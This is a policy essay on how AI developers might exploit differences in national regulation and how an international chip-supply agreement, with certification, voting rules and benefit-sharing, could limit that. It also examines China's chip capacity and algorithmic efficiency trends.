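Arbitrage can become normal in an industry where firms can cheaply change which country's rules apply to them. A ship is subject to the safety and labour laws of the country that registers it, and owners can choose almost any country. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, mostly for foreign owners. Low taxes and crewing costs also attract owners, so this figure does not measure how many are avoiding safety rules. Other governments responded by inspecting foreign-registered ships in their ports and detaining unsafe ones.

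Moving profits is also cheap, because it mostly takes paperwork. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2023) estimated in *The Missing Profits of Nations* that multinational companies shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. Training runs are far harder to move than profits, since they need buildings, power and chips. But a developer could move its legal home almost as easily as a shipowner could, if its staff and data centres stayed where they were.

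Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) found in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* that banks moved funds to countries with fewer regulations. This pattern was much stronger when the receiving country was developed and had strong property and creditor rights. If developers behave like banks, the most likely compute haven is a rich, stable country with reliable courts and electricity. Supplier states would probably consider that country a friend and be slower to cut it off, which would lower *q*.

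### What AI companies have done

Chinese companies have moved a lot of their computing abroad. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was in talks to lease clusters of 8,000 or more chips in Europe, mainly to run finished models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

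These companies were getting around American export controls, which kept the best chips out of China, so their moves are weak evidence about whether developers flee AI safety rules. ByteDance also had ordinary commercial reasons for going to Malaysia, as it earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and planned to serve customers there. Malaysia is also not a very good example of a compute haven, because it has required permits for the onward shipment of advanced US chips since July 2025.

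American companies may also build abroad because they run short of power or sites at home. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* begins with these domestic limits. A cluster in a lightly regulated country is therefore evidence of regulatory arbitrage only if something else, such as company statements or documents, shows that the rules influenced the choice.

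The best evidence that companies respond to AI-related rules comes from products they delayed or withheld. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Using public sources, GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation. The report has not gone through formal peer review.

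Most of these regulatory cases concerned data protection, especially the use of personal data for training. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any delay, though the act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Companies released models in Europe more promptly over time. Among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026, GovAI found none that a company had delayed or withheld there.

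The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, but delays were more common in the EU. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. A comparison of the laws alone would miss these differences. Some of the gap came from uncertainty, which regulators can reduce without weakening any rule.

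Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, is a recent example. In June 2026, Apple said the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, prevented it from launching the assistant on iPhones and iPads in the EU, according to Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage*. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* reports that when the assistant came out in September, Apple still withheld it from the EU and China but not from the UK. Apple was negotiating with regulators while publicly blaming them, so its account may be incomplete.

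Companies can also change their legal home for reasons other than regulation. Tech Trenches' *Europe Regulated Itself Out of the AI Race*, an opinion newsletter critical of EU regulation, notes that a Swedish team built the AI company Lovable but registered it in Delaware for access to investors. It also notes that the American and Chinese companies with the largest data protection fines, including Meta and Amazon, all stayed in the European market. If large fines did not drive them out, the cost of safety testing probably would not either, though smaller companies with fewer European customers might leave.

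Contrary to what the theory predicts, Anthropic asked California's governor to let the state seek court orders against models that pose a serious risk, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A developer may support strict rules because it believes in them, or because it expects them to burden its rivals more than itself.

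After the US restricted Anthropic's models, Austria proposed that the EU host the company. Aaj News' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) quotes a letter from the Austrian digital minister, Alexander Pröll, that mentions "legal certainty" and access to the European market. The EU has the broadest binding rules on frontier AI, so Austria was hardly offering lighter regulation. Pröll conceded that people would doubt the plan was feasible, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026).

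There is good evidence that companies move computing abroad to get chips and that they delay products because of data protection law, but there is so far no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving a training run or its headquarters to escape AI safety rules. Yew and colleagues likewise found little documented avoision of the AI Act (conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion), which they attribute to the law being new. Most leading developers also have little reason to move, because they are American and face few national safety rules at home.

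### Competition among allies

The chip penalty does not deter companies from moving from a strict member of the agreement to a more lenient one. Every certified country can buy chips, so the company would not risk losing access to them and *q* is zero. In the earlier example, the company would leave because moving would save it $200 million and cost $50 million. Governments inside the agreement could therefore still compete for developers by lowering their rules to the common minimum.

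The EU has agreed to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, according to Економічна правда's *Щось пішло не так. Перше у світі регулювання штучного інтелекту відтерміновують* (in Ukrainian). Companies had pressed for relief. Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, warned that much of the roughly €1 billion the company had set aside for industrial AI would go to the United States and China unless the EU changed its approach, according to Techzine's *Siemens warns EU regulations are slowing down AI investments*.

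Competition for investment was probably one reason for the delay. Another was that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. Busch was trying to influence the law when he made his warning, so it is weak evidence of where Siemens would invest. The EU did not postpone its rules for the largest general-purpose models or the start of their enforcement.

Countries can also apply the same law differently. The EU's AI Act relies on national authorities to run regulatory sandboxes, supervised programmes in which companies develop and test AI systems. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns of "sandbox arbitrage", where developers choose the country whose authority interprets the act most favourably. The paper recommends that member states coordinate through the AI Board, where their representatives meet. If the EU needs such coordination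 even with a single regulation and shared courts, a looser group of countries would need it more.

In the United States, the dispute is over whether states should regulate AI at all. In April 2026, xAI sued to block a Colorado law on AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, housing, education and health care. It argued that the law violates free speech and that a patchwork of state rules hampers innovation. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's xAI sues US' Colorado over state's new AI law* also reports that President Trump's advisers want a streamlined national framework instead, while California's attorney general warned against relying on Congress alone.

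A single federal law would stop companies from exploiting differences between state laws, but its effect on safety would depend on its content. If Congress overrode the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois without replacing them, the United States would have no binding rules of this kind for an auditor to certify. It would then fail the test that, as the largest supplier of chips, it was meant to help apply to others.

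Fear of competition from countries outside the group can also weaken rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports OpenAI's warning that AI development will move to places with minimal oversight, and that even modest compliance duties could undermine US national security. The paper replies that China has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023, including security assessments before a model's release. These rules are evidence against the claim that Chinese developers face no regulatory burden, but they also control political content, so they are a poor guide to how well China limits catastrophic risks.

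### Rules that follow the company

A government can regulate companies headquartered on its territory wherever they train their models. Belfield considers rules both for training runs inside a country and for companies based there. Under a headquarters rule, a developer cannot avoid its duties by moving a training run or renting computing abroad. The US rule on remote access already classifies customers by where they are headquartered.

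The developer could still try to move its headquarters abroad. The essay *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the American government could easily prevent this. The president can restrict chip exports without a vote in Congress. If he declares an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, he can also use emergency economic powers to freeze assets and block transactions with foreign parties. A departing company would risk losing its chips, its models, its American investors and any bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States.

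A commenter on the essay objected that the company could move to Europe and keep renting American data centres. It would still depend on American suppliers, so Washington could threaten to cut it off. Another objection is that the administration has been fairly relaxed about selling chips abroad. The essay answers that those sales earn money for American companies, while the United States would gain little if a leading developer left.

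The essay makes a strong case that an established American developer could not leave against the government's will. It does not show that the government would use this power to enforce safety rules. Few other countries could stop an established developer from leaving, and none can stop founders from registering a new company abroad, as Lovable's founders did. Rules tied to a developer's headquarters therefore work best for large American developers, which means they depend on the United States adopting good rules.

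### Access to the market

Market-access rules apply to anyone who sells in a country. The EU AI Act works this way, and it can also cover foreign systems that nobody sells in the EU if people there use their output. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that even a model its developer never releases publicly may fall under the act. A developer that wants European customers therefore saves little in compliance costs by moving abroad.

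The developer's remaining option is to give up those customers. If the rules cost $200 million to follow and European sales bring in $1 billion in profit, the developer complies. If a smaller country imposed the same rules alone and sales there would bring in only $20 million in profit, the developer would not sell there. Small countries gain most by copying the rules of a large market, since the developer can then comply once and sell in all of them.

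GovAI's count of delays suggests that market access gives European regulators leverage. Companies held back some releases but mostly returned to the market. The EU waited for the highest-ranked model only once, when Claude 3 Opus reached its web users 71 days late. Rules tied to market access would put no pressure on a developer that works only for its own government or sells nothing in the strictly regulated market. The import bans that Trager and colleagues propose would put indirect pressure on some of these developers through their customers.

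### A common minimum

A common minimum standard reduces arbitrage among members by limiting how much a company can save by moving. Suppose moving costs a developer $50 million, and compliance costs it $300 million in the strictest member country and $100 million in the most lenient. Moving from the strictest to the most lenient would cut its compliance costs by $200 million. If the group raises its minimum so that compliance costs at least $260 million in every member country, that saving falls to $40 million, which is less than the cost of moving, so the developer stays.

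This works even if the members' rules still differ, as long as the gap is smaller than the cost of moving. But that cost depends on the kind of move. A new company choosing where to register pays almost nothing, so even a small gap could matter to it.

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) describes a trade-off for governments. If their rules differ, companies can exploit the differences, but if each government insists on applying its own rules, the market splits into incompatible parts. He expects this trade-off to push countries with similar interests to form clubs, but thinks high stakes and conflicting interests will also pull countries towards isolation. Heim and colleagues want many countries to adopt their scheme for cloud providers, but leave open how to persuade them.

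The minimum would also have to cover enforcement. If two members require $260 million worth of testing but one never checks that it was done, a developer willing to skip the tests could save that amount by moving there. Chips would keep arriving until auditors noticed and the group withdrew that member's certificate.

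## Who takes part, who decides and who is left out

A common minimum standard limits regulatory arbitrage only among the governments that accept it, and the chip penalty works only if the main chip suppliers take part. As of December 2026, the states that made AI chips, the states that tested models together and the states that regulated frontier developers by law were different groups.

| Group | Members | Main chip suppliers among them |
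|---|---|---|
| Main chip suppliers | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands | All five |
| AI safety institute network | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK, United States | United States, Japan, South Korea; the Netherlands through the EU |
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories by August 2026, including the EU, India, Kazakhstan and all ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration | United States, Japan, South Korea; Dutch status unclear |
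| San Francisco Declaration | Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, UAE, UK, United States | United States, Japan, South Korea |
| Binding frontier AI law | EU, South Korea, and three American states (New York from January 2027) | South Korea; the Netherlands through the EU; the United States in part |

South Korea is the only country on all five lists. The United States has binding rules only in some of its states, and Japan's AI law has no fines. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but was only a guest at the launch of Pax Silica.

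Accounts conflict about the Netherlands' status in Pax Silica. CEPA, a Washington think tank, described the country as a guest, but Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, reported that the Netherlands, Germany and Greece announced their participation in June.

Six of the ten San Francisco signatories also belong to the institute network. The other four, India, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, do not. Canada, the EU, France and Kenya belong to the network but had apparently not signed the declaration. The EU's absence matters most for a safety regime because it has the broadest frontier AI law. CEPA complained that Pax Silica had no clear entry criteria and seemed to value political alignment with Washington above industrial strength. European members joined in June 2026, which addresses part of that criticism, but the criteria remain unpublished.

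Joining these groups did not guarantee easier access to chips. Singapore and the UAE signed the declaration on 15 November, and the next day BIS released a rule naming both countries in new licence requirements. Israel also signed, but Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers of advanced chips face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

A friendly government's customs officers can still miss smuggled chips, so the rule does not contradict the declaration. BIS also weighs a country's export enforcement when it reviews licences, so cooperation might later earn Singapore better treatment. Singapore's first response was cautious. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) said the country was reviewing the controls.

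### When joining pays

Climate treaties face a similar problem, because every country benefits from lower emissions whether or not it cuts its own. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett modelled treaties that no higher authority can enforce. He found that when countries had much to gain from cooperating, only a few would stay in the agreement. Large agreements were stable mainly when they achieved little.

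In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus describes a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and penalize non-members with a tariff on imports from them. In his simulations, no ambitious club was stable without the tariff, but a small tariff could sustain a large club. Higher carbon prices made membership harder to sustain.

A chip agreement would use the denial of chips instead of a tariff. Suppose chips are worth 10 to an importer state, complying with the safety standard costs it 3, and members control a share *s* of the world's supply. An outsider can still buy from non-members, which is worth 10 × (1 − *s*). A member gets the full 10 but pays 3. The state therefore joins when

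10 − 3 > 10 × (1 − *s*), or 10*s* > 3.

Members need to control more than 30% of supply to attract this state. If the state had a large AI industry and a compliance cost of 6, members would need to control more than 60%.

This calculation assumes that members sell to each other without exception and never sell to outsiders. Let *p* be the chance that a member gets the chips it wants from the group, and *p*<sub>0</sub> the chance that an outsider does. The condition becomes

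10 × *s* × (*p* − *p*<sub>0</sub>) > 3.

If members control 90% of supply and *p* is 90%, a *p*<sub>0</sub> of 50% makes the left side 3.6, and the state joins. If *p*<sub>0</sub> rises to 60%, the left side falls to 2.7 and the state stays out.

The UAE and Singapore show two ways the offer can fail. For the UAE's approved recipients, *p*<sub>0</sub> is already close to 1, so a safety agreement would add little. Singapore has joined every American group on offer and still needs licences, so other governments have reason to doubt that *p* would be high.

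The order of joining also matters in the model, because one large supplier can raise *s* enough to bring in many importers. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with a similar problem. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no government had to follow its rules while membership was too small for the treaty to work.

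A chip agreement could take effect only once supplier countries with, say, 80% of advanced chip production had ratified it. The threshold would have to be based on production, because one based on the number of signatories could be met without Taiwan or the Netherlands.

### The supplier's temptation

Punishing an outsider costs a chip supplier more than it costs a member of Nordhaus's climate club. The supplier loses the profit on each sale it refuses, while the club member collects revenue from its tariff.

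A supplier's temptation to sell also grows as more of the other suppliers join the embargo. Suppose an outsider would pay up to 10 for chips that cost 6 to make. When several suppliers compete, the price might be 7, for a profit of 1. If all the others refuse to sell, the remaining supplier can charge nearly 10 and earn almost 4. If it expects the extra danger from the sale to cost it 3, it would turn down a profit of 1 but accept a profit of almost 4.

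A penalty slightly above 1 would change that decision, and so would a payment of the same size for refusing. The payment could come from importer states that benefit from a safer world without giving up any sales. But they would then be paying rich chipmaking countries, which a poorer importer would find hard to defend to its voters.

Expelling a large supplier is a weak threat because it also reduces the remaining members' leverage. If members control 90% of supply and expel a supplier that controls 25%, *s* falls to 65%. An importer's gain from membership then falls from 9 to 6.5, so an importer whose compliance cost is 7 leaves too. The group can safely expel a small importer, but fines or lost voting rights would be more credible threats against suppliers.

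### The fairness objection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. Other members promise never to acquire one. India refused to join and has long called the treaty discriminatory. In 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh described it as "nuclear apartheid". In 2008 the United States campaigned for India to be exempted from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's main condition for nuclear trade, and the group agreed. India, a large and friendly country, therefore gained access to nuclear trade without accepting the treaty.

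A chip agreement could divide countries that are allowed to build large AI clusters from those that are not, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) separates nuclear-weapon states from the rest. Certification would make this divide less permanent than the NPT's, which is based on a 1967 cut-off, because any state could qualify by regulating well. But the states that already have the chips would write most of the standard, and many others have little hardware to regulate.

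Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a survey of public cloud services that found data centre regions in only 39 countries. Thirty of those countries had regions offering graphics processors, the type of chip most often used for AI. China and the United States had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52. According to other figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI clusters and China has about 15%.

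These differences existed before any safety agreement, but a rule that treats countries equally on paper can preserve them. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let ordinary buyers in India and Singapore receive the same 50,000 advanced chips per country, or one chip for roughly every 29,000 Indians and one for every 120 Singaporeans. According to a Carnegie Endowment article, India and Israel complained about their place in the middle group. The article recommended a higher limit for India. It also recommended a clear route into the favoured group, partly to counter the impression that Washington meant to exclude the Global South permanently.

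The fairness objection is strongest when the countries that supply chips do not undergo the same audit as the countries that buy them. If inspectors can examine Brazil's regulator but not the American one, Brazil in effect needs a competitor's permission to buy chips. A country that fails the audit has less reason to complain if its suppliers face the same test, though it may still need help to pass.

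### What importer states want

Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and writes in his own name, so his paper is not the national government's position. He argues that restricting AI without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards unmonitored services and smuggled hardware. He would rather distribute AI widely and build safeguards into the chips, under an international institution with a role like the IAEA's.

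He writes mainly about models that anyone can download, and his evidence that restrictions move risk elsewhere is uneven. The smuggling cases bear directly on chip controls, but a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools is much weaker evidence of how countries would behave. His argument is also awkward for importer states, because a chip with built-in safeguards gives its foreign maker, or whoever holds the keys, some influence over its use.

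The divide Gomes describes may shrink as AI becomes cheaper. The price of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. Gomes answers that a country that can use AI cheaply still cannot train its own, and may send its data to foreign companies indefinitely. He is right about training, but not every country needs to train a frontier model. A health ministry that wants to translate medical advice may need only a reliable model that someone else has trained.

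Indian commentary puts more weight on industry. Sagar Sai, a policy specialist quoted by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, wants India to build capabilities "across the supply chain" instead of only consuming AI. He thinks international partnerships can speed this up, but that India must also reduce its critical dependencies. A state with that aim would value help with chip factories more than a larger import quota. That help would make it less dependent on its suppliers and so weaken their threat to cut it off.

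Malaysia's trade minister said in November that the country's data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. He spoke before BIS released its new rule, so the rule did not cause the decision, though he may have expected American pressure. The disclosures would give a future auditor useful evidence about hardware, but not about the safety of models.

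African governments have asked for money and infrastructure. The declaration from a 2025 summit in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. Kenya belongs to the safety institute network, but none of the ten San Francisco signatories is African or Latin American.

Gulf governments can pay for their own data centres, so subsidies matter less to them than predictable export licences. The UAE has already secured easier access to chips without any condition on its AI regulator, so it has little reason to reopen the terms.

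### Benefit-sharing and its risks

To answer the fairness objection, O'Keefe would require the countries that gain most from frontier AI to share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. Recipients would help design the programme from the start and choose the form that suits them. He admits that some in the Global South think the IAEA's programmes fell short of what it promised.

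The forms differ in what a country could keep if it left.

| Form of benefit | What the recipient keeps after leaving |
|---|---|
| Subsidised online access to models | Nothing, once the provider closes the accounts |
| Help adapting models to local needs | Skills and data; also the model, if it received the weights |
| Computing capacity reserved for running models | Nothing if the chips are abroad; the chips if they are at home |
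| Training for researchers and officials | The skills |
| Cash | Whatever it has received |
| Chips or model weights | The chips or weights |

Training officials is the safest of these, and it also helps a government pass the audit. A country whose hospitals or schools depend on online access may fear losing it during an unrelated dispute. Providers could promise a year's notice before cutting off essential services, but this would delay the penalty.

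A one-off gift can persuade a state to join but gives it no reason to stay. If members' share of supply has fallen to 20%, the earlier importer with a compliance cost of 3 saves 3 by leaving and loses chips worth 2, plus any continuing benefit *r*. It therefore stays only if *r* is greater than 1. A data centre it received years ago does not add to *r*, however valuable it is, because the state keeps it either way. The data centre may even make leaving easier by reducing the number of chips the country still needs to import.

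O'Keefe does not estimate the cost, but a modest programme is easy to price. Suppose members reserve 1,000 H100s for each of 50 countries, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

50 × 1,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 = $876 million a year.

Those 50,000 chips are about 0.3% of the 15 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide. The programme would therefore take little capacity from the leading AI states, though 1,000 chips would be few for a country as large as Nigeria.

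Dividing the bill could be harder than finding the chips. If every country except China joined and paid according to its share of AI cluster performance, the United States would pay about 88% (75 ÷ 85), or roughly $770 million a year, which Congress would have to approve repeatedly. O'Keefe notes that arms control bodies have often struggled for money. A levy on chip sales would provide steadier funding than annual donations, but it would raise prices for the importers the programme is supposed to help.

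China can make a competing offer with fewer conditions. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, describes cheap, freely downloadable Chinese models that are taking business from American ones. A discount on an American model is worth less to a government that can run a Chinese one on its own servers. Members would have to offer something a download does not provide, such as dependable computing capacity or engineers who speak the local language.

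### Exceptions for Washington

The United States applies different rules to itself and its partners. It has asked allies to coordinate export controls while letting Nvidia sell H200s to China in return for a 25% fee. Pablo Chavez, a technology policy specialist quoted by CEPA, called this "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." The November rule also exempts American-headquartered companies from licences that their competitors in Singapore and Brazil need.

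The second exception has a security justification, since American courts and officials can more easily exercise authority over an American company. But it also gives that company a commercial advantage, and a partner cannot tell from the rule how much each motive counted.

In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the letter's warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Under the draft, governments would have to choose between the American-led group and China's rival framework, although it did not name China. About two dozen countries had joined Pax Silica by then, so roughly ten of the recipients had signed only the Statement, a symbolic declaration of shared aims.

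Kazakhstan prompted the letter. It has large reserves of minerals used in chipmaking, and it is the only country known to belong to both Pax Silica, which it joined in June, and the Chinese framework, which it joined later. Reuters could not establish when the State Department would send the letter or whether officials would change it first.

The demand makes some sense from Washington's point of view, because a partner that takes part in both groups could pass on sensitive information. A US official told Reuters that such a country could not credibly present itself as a trusted partner. But a safety regime needs a different test, because under this one Kazakhstan could regulate its data centres strictly, satisfy every auditor and still lose access over its ties with China. A government that expects this will have less reason to pay for strict regulation.

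After his Asian trip in November, President Trump said he would bar American companies from building data centres abroad, though he had not yet discussed it with his advisers, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* (in Polish). He also suggested that exporting advanced chips had been destructive for the United States. If he imposed the ban, even a certified country would lose much of the investment that had made certification attractive.

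Some Europeans already object to depending on American decisions. Tao, citing Euronews, reports that France called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe". Tao writes for *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in publicising the split, but the French complaint fits the EU's wish to rely less on foreign suppliers.

### Voting rules that could restrain the largest supplier

Neither O'Keefe nor Belfield settles who would decide whether to expel a state. If one member controlled 55% of the group's chip supply, the voting rule would determine whether it could expel another state on its own and whether it could block an ally's expulsion.

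| Rule for expelling a state | Can the largest supplier expel alone? | Can it block an expulsion alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of states | No | No |
| Majority of votes weighted by chip supply | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimity, except for the accused state | No | Yes |
| Majority of suppliers and majority of importers | No | No |

If each state had one vote, importers could order an embargo that cost suppliers sales, so suppliers would probably reject this rule. Weighting votes towards suppliers would let them impose embargoes over importers' objections. A unanimity rule would let small states block US proposals, but the United States could also veto an embargo on a favoured customer with a bad safety record.

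Requiring a majority of both suppliers and importers is fairer. The Montreal Protocol similarly requires a two-thirds vote, including majorities of both developing and developed countries, to tighten its limits on chemicals. But a double majority may be slow to act when a country's regulator fails. Members could address this by letting an auditor's finding take effect after 60 days unless a majority of each group rejected it. The World Trade Organization similarly adopts dispute rulings unless every member present, including the winner, agrees to reject them.

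None of these rules would force an American official to approve a licence. The US government could respect every vote on safety and still refuse a certified country for reasons of national security. Members could at least require a supplier to state its ground for each refusal and report how often it refused certified countries. If American refusals were common, importers would then know that *p* was low before they paid for new regulators.

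The United States would accept such limits only in return for something it wanted. According to Carnegie's article, Japan and the Netherlands can delay new controls on chipmaking equipment and might, in the worst case, withdraw existing ones. They could offer firmer cooperation in exchange for a vote on who loses access to chips. The MATCH Act would weaken their bargaining position by letting the United States impose equipment controls without their agreement.

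### Whether to admit China

China has frontier developers and makes some of its own chips. If it were left out, its developers would not be bound by the common standard, and its chipmakers could supply other non-members. If China could meet a quarter of an importer's demand, members could control at most 75% of supply, and a state with a compliance cost of 8 would stay out. If China joined and kept to the rules, the members' share, *s*, could approach 100%, and the same state would join.

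O'Keefe leaves open whether China should be admitted. He notes that countries with different political systems face the same dangers, and that China has shown some willingness to prevent competition in AI from causing a catastrophe. Admitting China would also weaken the complaint that the standard is only a weapon against a rival.

One argument against including China is that membership could strengthen a military competitor. Chips that China received for civilian use could help its armed forces, and inspectors might not detect it. Members would also share sensitive information about security flaws and dangerous capabilities, and they would hesitate to show it to a government they accuse of stealing technology. If China had a veto, it could stop the group from acting against a Chinese developer.

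Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, a certified state may still be refused chips on security grounds. If the United States intends to refuse China its best chips either way, certification gives China no access it did not already have, and China would regulate only as far as its own interests required. To use chips as an incentive, the United States would have to name the chips it would sell and the evidence it would accept, and it has shown no sign of doing so for the sake of AI safety.

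In July 2026, Xi Jinping launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It gives countries that dislike American conditions an alternative. It could also make an agreement between two blocs more practical than a single club. Each bloc would certify its own members, and both would recognise a short list of common tests.

The talks between the two governments have made modest progress towards shared safety measures. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng also discussed an emergency channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The channel was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA, which cites Reuters.

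After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding, which concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations would count as major.

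Trump said he and Xi had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms, according to TVN24. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. On the day of the meeting, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports both this remark and his comment to Fox News that he and Xi wanted moderate safety rules. The two statements are compatible if he means national rules that governments coordinate informally, but they leave little room for an international body that certifies regulators.

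Chips remained a separate subject. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. Trump suggested that China might get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. He did not tie that prospect to anything China might do about AI safety.

Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely after the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing could see an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to.

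China and the members of a chip agreement could still share an incident channel and test methods if China stayed outside the agreement. Each side would learn of dangers that threatened it without handing over hardware. If the channel worked for several years, and Chinese regulators let outsiders check some of their findings, members would have better evidence for deciding whether to offer China chips in return for certification.

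## How long control of chips gives leverage, and what it costs

The threat to withhold chips works only while a state has no good alternative to importing them from the group. The state could buy Chinese chips or make its own. It could also train models with less compute, spread its chips across sites that inspectors overlook, or download a model someone else has trained.

### Chinese chips and memory

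Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best, performs about half as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power.

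Memory limits China's production of AI chips more than processors do. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC's advanced factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if they made nothing else, but these dies need fast, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls on it took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

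| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese firms can make | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Even the figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume by late November, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source.

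Epoch AI expects that Huawei would produce about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output, if it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. Smuggling ten times as much memory as China made would raise Huawei's output to 11% of Nvidia's, but would cost more than $40 billion. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. Nvidia would still have at least 85% of the two companies' combined output, even if its own output stopped growing after 2028. In the earlier participation model, a share that large is enough for an importer with a compliance cost of 8 to join.

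States that mainly want to run models have a better alternative in Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Running a model often depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory than on how many operations it can perform. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, half that of Nvidia's B300. At that price, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. But Huawei has few chips to export for now. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (in Russian) reports that Huawei executive Eric Xu says the company cannot meet demand even in China and supplies only a limited number of foreign customers.

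### The same capability with less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). This means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

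If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that needs *C* FLOP today needs

*C* ÷ *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

after *t* years. The table starts with a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and assumes a 90-day training run at 40% utilisation.

| Years from now | FLOP needed, threefold fall a year | H100s | FLOP needed, sixfold fall a year | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,000 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,000 |
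| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10,700 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 890 |
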